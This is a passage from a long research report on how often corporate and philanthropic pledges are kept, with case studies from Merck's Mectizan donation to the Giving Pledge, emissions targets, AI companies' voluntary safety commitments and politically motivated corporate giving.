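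Target still advertises the 5%. According to *People*, a page on its corporate site, it now uses the average pre-tax profit of the previous three years and counts donated products along with cash. Using an average protects charities when profits fall. If profits go from $6 billion to $5 billion to $4 billion, 5% of the average is $250 million, or 6.25% of the latest year's profit. This matters now because Target was reporting falling sales and profits in March 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Target sales, profits decline for another quarter*). Counting products favors Target, since it may donate goods it could not sell. On balance, Target has kept its promise but measures it more loosely.

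A pledge to give a percentage of profit is much easier to keep than a promise of a pension or a fixed wage. If profits halve, the company can halve its donation without breaking the pledge, so the charities bear the risk.

### How much companies usually give

Few American companies have come near 5%. Clotfelter (1985), in *Corporate Contributions*, used tax returns to trace giving as a share of profitable corporations' pre-tax income. The share was 0.28% in 1936, peaked at 1.19% in 1945 and was 0.79% in 1980. It tended to be highest when corporate taxes were high, as in the Second World War and the Korean War, because a deductible gift then cost the company less.

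Corporate giving peaked again in 1986, the last year before a large cut in the corporate tax rate. The Conference Board, a business research group, put giving at 2.4% of pre-tax earnings that year and 1.1% in 1997, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Share of Company Profits Given to Charity Drops From 2.4% to 1.1%* (1999). The coming tax cut gave companies good reason to bring gifts forward into 1986, so measuring from that year probably overstates the decline. Joseph Galaskiewicz's *An urban grants economy revisited* compared corporate giving in Minneapolis and St. Paul in 1979–81 and 1987–89 and found no evidence that it had fallen, or that chief executives' social networks had become less influential. Executives there presumably kept giving because they met socially and did not want to be the first to stop.

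The national share has stayed near 1% since then. It was 0.9% in 2022, and Purpose Possible's *What We Learned from the 2025 Giving USA Report* (2025) gives 1.1% for 2024. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that companies gave $43.67 billion in 2025, about 7% of all American giving. That was 3.1% more than in 2024, but almost unchanged after inflation.

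A typical large company gives less than these totals imply. *Corporate social investments are shifting* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the median company in a survey of businesses with more than $2 billion in revenue gave 0.39% of its pre-tax profit. Just over half of the companies with figures for both 2024 and 2025 gave less in 2025, while the top quarter gave more. Since the start of 2026, a company can deduct only the part of its giving that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, so one that gives 0.39% now gets no deduction.

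### Google's one percent

When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told prospective shareholders in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that it was not a conventional company. They also committed Google to contribute employees' time and about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form." Anyone who bought the shares therefore had notice of the promise, but the wording left Google free to decide what counted as a contribution.

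In October 2005, Google said it would spend the value of 3 million shares over the next 20 years, plus 1% of each year's profit. The shares equalled about 1% of the number it had at its listing and were then worth more than $900 million, while 1% of its 2004 profit was about $4 million. Google immediately set aside only $90 million, for a foundation. NextBillion (2005) reported that there was "no fixed schedule" for the rest.

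Google ran most of this work from inside the company. It used the name google.org for its foundation, some of its own projects, and its partnerships with and funding for nonprofits and businesses, according to a post on its official blog (Google, 2005). This structure gave google.org more freedom than a foundation has, since it could invest in a company or pay Google's own engineers. It also meant no outside trustees could insist on the 1%.

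The twenty years ended in October 2025. An undated page from Google gives totals of $2 billion in cash and $7 billion in advertising grants, which are free ads for nonprofits. It gives neither figure as a percentage, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $210 billion from 2021 through 2023, and 1% of that is $2.1 billion, already more than the cash total. The equity promise adds much more. After stock splits, the original 3 million shares have become 120 million, worth $24 billion at $200 each. Spending the value of 150,000 original shares each year would have cost much less, because most of the rise in share price came late, but the total would still have been roughly $6 billion at year-end prices.

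If $2 billion is all the cash Google has given, its cash giving fell well short of its promise. The promise's phrase "in some form" is broad enough to include advertising grants, which could close much of the gap. But free ads cost Google far less than their list price, particularly in space it might not have sold. The best verdict is "diluted", with less confidence than the other verdicts here because Google has never had to report its giving in the units it used in the promise.

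### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, gave 7.5% of its pre-tax profit to charity and was well known for its political campaigns. It had also listed its shares, which made it possible for a larger company to buy it. Unilever did so in 2000 for $326 million. (A foundation with a controlling stake could have refused to sell.)

The founders and directors knew what they might lose and negotiated unusually strong protection. The merger agreement created an independent board and let most of its members choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could go to court to defend them. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

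This arrangement worked tolerably well for two decades. Unilever cut jobs early on and Ben & Jerry's board considered suing, but relations improved, and Ben & Jerry's kept campaigning on issues such as climate change and racial justice. Relations broke down seriously in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream in those territories. The board sued, a federal judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December.

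Ben & Jerry's board went back to court in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking in support of Palestinians. In 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of the company's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September and said that the independence promised in 2000 was gone.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within weeks, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on service on the Ben & Jerry's board, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors ineligible from January 2026. Magnum defended the change as good governance and pointed to an audit that criticized controls at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Mittal rejected the audit as an attempt to discredit her.

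Term limits are common and sensible on many boards, but the parent company wrote this one, and it removed the parent's leading critic. The promise of an independent social mission is now weaker. The contract helped because it gave the board standing to sue, which Pullman's tenants never had, and for about twenty years the owner found it easier to cooperate than to fight. But it could not give the board control over the budget or the chief executive, and a board without that control can do little more than object.

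### Merck's free medicine

Merck, the American drug company, had no contract with the people it promised to help. In the 1970s its scientists developed ivermectin, which kills parasites in animals, then found it also worked against river blindness. Black flies spread the worm that causes this disease, mostly in poor parts of Africa. A dose clears the young worms but leaves most of the adults alive, so people need treatment at least once a year for a decade or more.

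Roy Vagelos, Merck's chief executive, looked for governments and aid agencies that would buy the drug and found none. In October 1987 he announced that Merck would give it away, under the name Mectizan, to everyone who needed it for as long as they needed it. He set no limit on the quantity or the cost.

Merck has kept that promise for 39 years. In that time, four chief executives have followed Vagelos. The company withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, which led to a $4.85 billion settlement, and went through a large merger with Schering-Plough in 2009. It extended the donation in 1998 to lymphatic filariasis, another disease caused by worms, and now supplies hundreds of millions of treatments a year. Several Latin American countries have eliminated river blindness, and in 2025 Niger became the first in Africa to do so.

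Merck could afford this much more easily than it sounds. A treatment is a few small tablets, and Merck was already making the ingredient in bulk for animals. It lost no sales, because neither the patients nor their governments could have paid, and farmers and pet owners kept buying the veterinary versions. Merck could also deduct part of the cost from its taxes.

Stopping, on the other hand, would have been embarrassing and easy to notice. Merck let a committee of outside experts, based at a nonprofit in Atlanta, decide who should receive the drug, and it worked with the World Health Organization and national health ministries. They would all have known at once if shipments had stopped, as would Merck's employees, who were proud of the program. Vagelos thought the program helped Merck recruit scientists. In the terms of Moriguchi's model, the harm to Merck from breaking the promise would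 have far outweighed the small savings.

Merck's donation of Mectizan is the best case for trusting a promise that nobody can enforce, but it is a poor match for the largest AI pledges. The number of people at risk of river blindness limited Merck's costs, while the cost of a pledge of shares or profits grows with the business. Free access to an AI model for people who could never pay would be much closer to Merck's donation, as long as computing stayed cheap.

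### What usually comes before a cut

Of the reasons companies drop their promises, recession has the most evidence. Many employers dropped their welfare programs in the slump after the First World War, a decade before the Depression, and Stobbe finds that corporate giving has risen and fallen with pre-tax profit over the past two decades. Promises of a fixed benefit are the most vulnerable, because their cost stays the same when profits fall.

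Takeovers are probably the next most dangerous event, although the evidence is thinner. A new owner may have paid a price that assumes it can cut costs. In PRovoke Media's *Corporate Philanthropy Now Part of Business Strategy*, Sophia Muirhead of the Conference Board expected mergers to "accelerate the contributions decline." At Ben & Jerry's, the harm took two decades to become serious, by which time the promise had begun to lose Unilever money and political support elsewhere.

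A change of chief executive seems to matter less than one might expect. Dayton Hudson and Merck each kept their commitments through several such changes, perhaps because each new leader inherited a working program and people who would have noticed if it ended. The danger is greater when an owner picks the new chief executive to change course, as the Ben & Jerry's board alleged in 2025.

A stock-market listing is the weakest predictor of the four. Dayton's sold shares to the public in 1967 and kept its 5% rule, while Google made its promise as part of its listing. But a listing lets ownership change hands, which can expose a company to an unwanted bid. Anthropic's founders have reduced that risk with their special voting share.

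A windfall clause would largely avoid the problem of recession, because under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal a company owes little until its annual profits approach 1% of gross world product.

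## How often are large voluntary pledges kept when someone counts?

The histories of Merck and Ben & Jerry's help explain why promises hold or fail, but not how often they hold, which a few researchers have tried to count. Of 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, 61% reported meeting them. Of 22 American signers of the Giving Pledge who have died, 8 gave away the promised half of their wealth. The results differ partly because the promises did, and partly because researchers made different choices about deadlines and about how to count companies that said nothing.

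### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. The promise is not legally binding, and the organizers do not track who has given what. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) estimated signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants tighter rules on philanthropy. They used foundation tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements to study two groups: the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, and the 22 American signers from any year who had died.

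Each signer's score was their total giving divided by the sum of that giving and their current wealth. Laura and John Arnold, who had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, scored 62%. None of the other 31 living signers from 2010 who were still billionaires reached 50%, and the group's average was 17.8%. Many had given a good deal, but their fortunes grew faster. The group's combined wealth rose by 166% after inflation, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's wealth rose by more than 2,900%. Under this formula, a donor who gives away half of a $10 billion fortune scores 50% on the day of the gift, but only 20% if the other half later grows to $20 billion.

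One success out of 32 makes the pledge look worse than it is. The 32 exclude 11 living signers who were no longer billionaires, seven of them largely because they had given so much away. If all seven had given at least half, the count would be 8 of 43, or 19%. More importantly, the pledge allows signers to leave the money in their wills, so most living signers have not broken it, because their gifts are not yet due.

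The 22 signers who have died are a fairer test. Eight of them gave away at least half their wealth, counting bequests, and one of the eight, the duty-free shopping magnate Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. The average share given was 43%. These figures are provisional because some estates are still open, and they also contain errors. The eight reported as succeeding and the 13 reported as falling short add up to 21 signers, not 22. The reported wealth of the 14 who signed in 2010 is $59 billion, more than the $43.4 billion total for all 22.

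The 2010 signers had given about $206 billion, and 80% of it went to private foundations, usually their own, rather than straight to working charities. The pledge allows this, but the donor or the donor's family typically still decides where the money goes and when. In 2023 the living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, a higher rate than most foundations. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the median for American foundations with more than $1 billion at 5.1% in 2024, barely above the legal minimum of 5%. The audit probably misses some giving, since donor-advised funds do not have to name their donors.

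By 2026 the Giving Pledge was losing support. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* reports that a few dozen billionaires joined in the past five years, compared with more than a hundred in the first five. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to leave (Angelo 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase withdrew in 2024, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle "amended" his commitment with for-profit efforts in mind. That change seems to have diluted Ellison's pledge.

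Buffett (2010), in *My Philanthropic Pledge*, promised more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy during his life or at death, and that pledge is not yet due. He had also promised in 2006 to give shares to the Gates Foundation every year for the rest of his life. He stopped in mid-2026, after $48 billion in gifts, and redirected the money to his family's foundations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly*. Lake (2026), in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*, reports that he was distancing himself from Gates during the investigation into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He diluted the promise to the Gates Foundation by changing the beneficiary, although charity as a whole may lose nothing.

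Signing the Giving Pledge does not reliably predict who gives. Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, reports that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, a signatory.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are easier to score because they have a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. It used the annual surveys that companies fill in for CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

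633 companies (60.8%) achieved their targets, meaning they reported 100% progress or marked the target "achieved". Another 88 (8.5%) failed, meaning they reported in 2021 that they had fallen short. The remaining 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared, meaning the companies stopped reporting on unmet targets before 2021.

Companies were therefore more than three times as likely to stop mentioning an unmet target as to report missing it. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of Finnair's 2020 target in the Finnish national airline's financial statements for that year, which had new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

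Some companies dropped a target because they had set a tougher one, but of the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from emissions data, 63% would have failed. The pandemic explains little of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the press or rating agencies for companies that missed their targets, although announcing a target had improved companies' press coverage and environmental ratings. Only three of the 88 failures made the news, and in each case the company had admitted the failure in its own reports. Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure, perhaps because admitting failure is more damaging there.

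The main weakness of the study is that companies reported their own results. The study also makes their record look better by leaving out companies that stopped answering the survey and by counting a company as a success if it achieved one target, even if another of its targets disappeared. Meeting a target may also have cost little, because renewable power was getting cheaper.

### The money pledged after George Floyd's murder

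After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, American companies pledged money for racial equity. A year later, the research firm Creative Investment Research counted $50 billion in pledges but only $250 million, or 0.5%, that companies had spent or committed to a specific initiative (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021, *American companies pledged $50 billion to Black communities*). The firm relied on press releases (Marketplace, 2021), so it would have missed any payment that a company did not announce.

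The Washington Post made a more careful count that August, reprinted in The Nation Thailand as *Corporate Americas $50 billion promise to confront racial justice* (2021). It surveyed the 50 most valuable public companies, and 44 supplied data. The companies had pledged $49.5 billion, and 37 of them confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion, or 3.4%. More than 90% of the pledged money was loans or investments that the companies could profit from. Only $4.2 billion was grants, and about $70 million of that went to groups focused on criminal justice, the issue that had caused the protests.

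Both counts came too early to judge pledges that ran for five or ten years. JPMorgan Chase accounted for about three-fifths of the Post's total. In October 2020 it promised $30 billion over five years, and by April 2024 it reported more than $30 billion of progress (Umoh 2024, *JPMorgan says its $30B racial equity pledge is nearly complete*). Bank of America has also announced that it completed a $1.25 billion pledge (Fox Business, *Five years after George Floyd protests, top companies change their tune*).

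By its own account, JPMorgan kept its pledge. But most of the money was mortgages, refinancing and loans for rental housing, and only a little over $1 billion was philanthropy. The $12 billion for home loans, spread over five years, was a 28% increase on the bank's 2019 lending to Black and Latino borrowers. The loans may have helped many families, but they also expanded the bank's ordinary business.

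Later pledges are even harder to follow. McKinsey counted about $340 billion in pledges by October 2022, but its *Following the money for racial justice* reports that most commitments since 2021 came without a breakdown of how companies would use the funds. Companies, foundations and other organizations in greater Boston pledged about $1 billion. Five years later, The Boston Globe's *Post George Floyd, a look at Boston's billion dollar promise* reported that it was difficult to tell what the money had bought.

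Companies also promised to diversify their workforces, and they did best on their boards, which outsiders could easily check. Nanyang Technological University's *The Hidden Cost of Corporate Diversity Pledges* (2025) reports that companies added Black directors while the Black share of their employees fell.

### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business lobby. They committed to deliver value to all "stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no numerical target or deadline, so the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for indirect evidence that the signers meant it.

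Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) began by asking companies whether the board had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said yes. As they pointed out in *'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, a chief executive would normally take a real change of purpose to the board.

In their larger test, reported in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) checked the governance guidelines, bylaws, filings and directors' pay of more than 100 public companies that had joined the Roundtable's statement, up to two years after the signing. Many companies had updated their guidelines, but generally without raising the status of stakeholders. When shareholders filed proposals about putting the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that it required no changes, and none accepted that it did. Among companies whose chief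 executives sat on the Roundtable's board, 68% did not mention stakeholders in the documents, according to Board Agenda (2021).

These tests are weak because they cover only paperwork. A company could raise wages without changing its bylaws, and one that thought it already treated stakeholders well would also reply that it had nothing to change. Two accounting researchers, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal, studied conduct instead and found that signers had more labor and environmental violations than other companies in their industries. That is evidence against the charitable reading that signers already treated stakeholders well, but the statement was so vague that none of the four verdicts fits it well.

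### Who decided when the pandemic was over

Two drug companies made promises during Covid-19 that would last until the pandemic ended, and neither promise named an outside body to decide when it had ended.

AstraZeneca, which developed a vaccine with the University of Oxford, promised in 2020 to sell it without profit during the pandemic, and to keep doing so permanently in poorer countries. The Financial Times reported in October 2020 that an agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer let AstraZeneca treat the pandemic as over from July 2021. The company waited until November 2021 to announce that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, but the World Health Organization did not end its global emergency until May 2023.

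By then AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied billions of doses, most at a few dollars each, and AstraZeneca kept the no-profit price for poorer countries. It therefore kept the more valuable part of its promise. For richer countries, the fairest verdict is "diluted", because AstraZeneca set its own end date, which fell 18 months before the emergency ended.

Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it limited the promise to manufacturers supplying 92 low- and middle-income countries, and made that part permanent. It expected companies elsewhere to respect its patents. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, but sought no damages for the period before the March announcement. An English judge later rejected the two companies' argument that the original pledge still protected them after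 March 2022.

Moderna ended its pledge early for most of the market, once competitors were earning tens of billions of dollars from similar vaccines. It had also given up little by making the original promise, because copying an mRNA vaccine takes manufacturing know-how as well as permission, and Moderna had not promised to share its know-how.

### AI companies' record on other promises

Few of the benefit-sharing pledges AI companies have made are already due, but their safety promises are older. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the full team settled disagreements.

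The companies met a little over half of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. This seriously limits the security scores, because a company may have good reason to keep its security methods secret. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had changed their behavior because of the commitments or were already doing these things.

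In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The two leaders of the team responsible left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

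OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, which was less than it sounded because the company's total was growing quickly. OpenAI could presumably still supply that much before July 2027 at little cost. But it had promised the computing power to a particular team, which it then closed, so the pledge is best classified as "abandoned".

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025, and two of its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. The promise had no end date, so it had not expired, and Google abandoned it openly, which makes it easy to score as broken.

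### Why no single rate follows

A forecaster would normally start with a base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. The table lists the results that might provide one.

| Promise | Sample and period | Counted as kept if | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge, living signers | 32 billionaires and couples, 2010–2025 | Gave half of wealth | 1 of 32 | Signers may wait until death |
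| Giving Pledge, dead signers | 22, any signing year | Gave half, including bequests | 8 of 22 | Open estates; inconsistent totals |
| Emissions targets | 1,041 companies, targets ending in 2020 | Company reported success | 61% met, 9% failed, 31% disappeared | Self-reported |
| Racial-equity pledges | 50 companies, May 2020–August 2021 | Company confirmed payment | 3.4% of the money | Counted too early |
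| Business Roundtable statement | More than 100 companies, 2019–2021 | Governance documents changed | Almost no change | Tests paperwork, not conduct |
| White House AI commitments | 16 companies, 2023–2024 | Public evidence of action | Just over half of indicators | Silence scores zero |
| AstraZeneca's no-profit price | One promise, from 2020 | No profit during the pandemic | Kept for poorer countries, diluted for richer ones | "Pandemic" undefined |
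| Moderna's patent pledge | One promise, from 2020 | No enforcement during the pandemic | Diluted | "Pandemic" undefined |
| OpenAI's computing power | One promise, from 2023 | 20% went to alignment research | Abandoned | Relies on insiders' accounts |
| Google's weapons pledge | One promise, 2018–2025 | List stayed in force | Abandoned | A single, famous case |

Averaging these results would be a mistake because they measure different things. A company that cuts emissions by 24% may save money on energy, while a billionaire who gives away half a fortune gets none of it back. The pledges also have different deadlines. Jeff Bezos's $10 billion Earth Fund is about a quarter spent with four years left (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). An auditor could accurately call that pledge either badly behind schedule or not yet due.

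The emissions study's success rate depends heavily on how targets that disappeared without a reported outcome are counted. The rate is 61% if all of them count as failures and 88% if they are left out. If they failed at the 63% rate that Jiang and colleagues calculated for some of them, the success rate is about 72%.

Auditors also tend to choose famous promises, which could bias the results in either direction. Broken promises are more newsworthy than kept ones, so the single cases in the table probably make companies look worse than they are. But Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more press coverage of their emissions met their targets more often, so obscure pledges may be kept less often than the ones researchers study.

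The closest comparison for Anthropic's founders is the 22 Giving Pledge signers who have died, since they too promised a share of a personal fortune with no deadline except death. Eight of the 22 kept their pledges. Even if they were a random sample of wealthy donors, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 57%. The founders' pledge is also harder to keep, because they promised 80% rather than half.

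## Why do companies give, and what do they get in return?

Knowing why a company gives helps predict when it will stop. Most companies give for several reasons, and a self-interested gift can do as much good as a generous one. But some corporate charity in the United States follows the donor's political interests, and some mainly serves the chief executive's own interests. AI companies now fund researchers and nonprofits that also have views on how governments should regulate AI.

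### Six motives

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole divide corporate giving into three kinds. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses this division as its starting point. A company may expect to profit from a gift, its customers or staff may want it to give on their behalf, or its managers may be spending shareholders' money on their own favorite causes. The table divides these kinds further because each motive should fail at a different time.

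| Motive | What the giver gets | When giving should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The good that the gift does | When the money runs out, or someone less generous takes over |
| Reputation | Goodwill from customers and the public | When people stop noticing |
| Staff morale | Easier hiring and more loyalty | When workers become easy to replace |
| Managers' private benefit | Social standing for the chief executive | When the executive leaves, or has to bear more of the cost |
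| Political influence | Access to officials, or support from recipients | When the official loses power |
| Heading off taxes or regulation | A weaker law, or none | When the threat passes, or when the law passes anyway |

Several earlier cases fit these predictions. American employers dropped many benefits in the 1930s, when they could easily replace a worker who left. Companies stopped mentioning emissions targets that hardly anyone was tracking. A single case rarely isolates one motive, though. Giving away medicine improved Merck's reputation and pleased its scientists, and its chief executive may also have simply wanted to prevent blindness.

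Altruism is the hardest motive to test, because a generous company and a self-interested one behave alike as long as giving benefits the company. Anthropic probably offered to match its employees' pledges largely for the sake of staff morale, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the research.

### Ludlow

The Rockefeller family held a controlling stake in the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which mined coal in southern Colorado. Its miners lived in company houses and received part of their pay in scrip, a private currency that only company stores accepted. *The Ludlow Massacre* recounts that John D. Rockefeller Jr. dismissed his staff's reports of unrest. In September 1913 the miners went on strike, mainly to make the company recognize their union. They and their families had to leave the company houses and moved into tents.

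On April 20, 1914, Colorado National Guard soldiers and company guards fought strikers at the Ludlow tent colony and burned it down. About twenty people died, including two women and eleven children who suffocated in a pit beneath a tent. Two weeks earlier, Rockefeller Jr. had told a congressional committee that he would support his managers' refusal to recognize the union, whatever the consequences.

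That year the Rockefeller Foundation, whose president was Rockefeller himself, hired William Lyon Mackenzie King to study labor relations. King, a former Canadian labor minister who later became prime minister, also advised Rockefeller on the Colorado company. He designed a plan under which miners elected representatives to discuss complaints with managers. The company adopted it in 1915 but still refused to recognize the union. *Memoires of a Massacre* (2005) notes that the plan brought the company some good press.

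Congress had already created a Commission on Industrial Relations, led by the Missouri lawyer Frank Walsh, to investigate the causes of labor conflict. In January 1915 it began hearings in New York on the large foundations. According to *Would Hit the Size of Foundations*, a contemporary newspaper report, the first witness was Samuel Untermyer, who had led a congressional inquiry into Wall Street's "money trust". Rockefeller Jr. appeared before Walsh again in May. The New York Times' *Rockefeller Says He Tries to Be Fair* (1915) reported that he came with King and Starr Murphy, the lawyer who had argued for the foundation's federal charter.

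The commissioners could not agree on their conclusions, and Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014), a history blog, notes that their final report was three reports. The harshest, which Walsh and the labor members supported, drew on letters between the Rockefellers and their staff. It quoted the letter inviting King, in which Rockefeller and the foundation's secretary asked for his help in their "purely corporate capacity" as owners and directors of large industries. King had also told the commission that he would not publish what he found in Colorado. Walsh's side concluded that the study existed to promote Rockefeller's business interests.

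Walsh's side also thought foundations could change institutions that depended on them. Several colleges had given up their religious affiliations to qualify for Carnegie money, and Walsh's side reasoned that a college willing to do that would change its teaching too. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations together had an income at least twice what the federal government spent on education and social service. Walsh's side would have liked to abolish such foundations, but could not find a definition that separated them from other charities. It proposed instead that any nonprofit with more than $1 million and more than one function should need a federal charter, with these terms:

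- a limit on the foundation's size and an exact list of its powers;
- no adding of unspent income to the fund, and no spending of more than 10% of the principal in a year;
- government inspection of its finances, and public reports;
- no new line of work without the trustees' unanimous consent and six months' notice to Congress.

It also wanted Congress to spend more on education and social service, as a counterweight.

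The letters are good evidence of why Rockefeller hired King. The wider claim was a prediction that foundations would inevitably follow the interests of the companies whose shares they held, but the Rockefeller Foundation spent most of its money in the following years on public health and medicine. Congress did not adopt the charter plan. The foundation was embarrassed and largely avoided labor questions for some time afterward.

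Rockefeller kept his pledge to fund his foundation, but the foundation paid for work that helped his company resist a union. Critics call this capture, where a donor uses giving to gain influence over recipients, regulators or public debate.

### Grants that follow committee seats

Letters like Rockefeller's rarely become public, so Bertrand and colleagues looked for political motives in tax returns. They collected records of grants made by 324 foundations tied to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. They used lobbying reports to identify the issues each company cared about most, then worked out which House members sat on committees that handled those issues. When a congresswoman joins the financial services committee, she immediately matters more to a bank, although the needs of her district have not changed.

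They then tracked how each foundation's giving to a district changed over time, allowing for general shifts in what the foundation gave and in what the district received. When the number of relevant issues a member covered rose by 10%, the foundation's gifts to charities in the district rose by about 0.4%, and campaign donations from the company's political action committee (PAC) rose by about 6.4%.

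Bertrand and colleagues used these two figures to estimate how much corporate charity is political. They assumed that all PAC money is political and that political charity responds just as strongly to a committee seat. If all charity were political, it would have risen by 6.4%, as PAC money did. It rose by about a sixteenth of that, so roughly 6.3% of it is political, with a margin of error from 2.7% to 10.4%. American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be $1.13 billion, 2.5 times what corporate PACs gave candidates that year.

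The dollar figure is less certain than the pattern behind it. If a committee seat raises the value of a campaign donation twice as much as that of a charitable gift, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The estimate also applies a result from corporate foundations to all corporate giving, although foundations account for less than a third of it. Companies do not have to disclose direct gifts, and a company with something to hide would presumably give that way. Bertrand and colleagues also did not measure whether companies got anything in return.

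Their other tests support the same conclusion. When a member left Congress, corporate foundations gave less to the district, then gave more again as the successor gained seniority. PAC donations followed the same pattern. A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar nonprofit without one. This comparison is weaker evidence, because well-known charities attract both politicians and donors.

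Political donations to charity can be small. In 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees, its foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the financial services committee. But if only 6.3% of corporate giving is political, political influence is a poor explanation for corporate charity as a whole.

### Comments that echo the donor

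Companies can also benefit from what recipients tell the government. A federal agency usually has to publish a draft of a rule and consider public comments before issuing it. Officials may trust a charity's comment more than a company's because the charity seems to have nothing to gain.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched almost a million comments that organizations submitted on government rules between 2003 and 2016 with corporate foundations' grants. A given company and nonprofit rarely commented on the same rule in the same year, but they were 76% more likely than average to do so if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. This estimate allows for how often the pair usually commented together. In the strictest test, donations made the year after the comments had no such link, which makes it less likely that companies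 were simply supporting groups with similar long-term interests.

A recent donation also made the two comments more alike. Bertrand and colleagues compared their wording by computer, giving more weight to rare words, and found that their similarity score rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much such scores vary. The effect is small and only marginally statistically significant.

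Agencies publish an explanation with each final rule. The wording of that explanation was closer to a company's comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation, when a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented. In those cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Agencies therefore seem to have given these companies more attention, but similar wording does not show that any rule changed.

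Companies may be buying comments from nonprofits. A less troubling explanation is that they give money to nonprofits that already agree with them so that those groups can take part. Either way, officials could be misled, because they hear more from one side without knowing who paid. Bertrand and colleagues measured how negative the comments were and found that a donation made no difference to how closely the company's tone matched the nonprofit's. This suggests that companies were not funding their opponents, but it gives no sign that recipients had changed their minds. There is better evidence that donations help friendly groups speak up than that they change what those groups believe.

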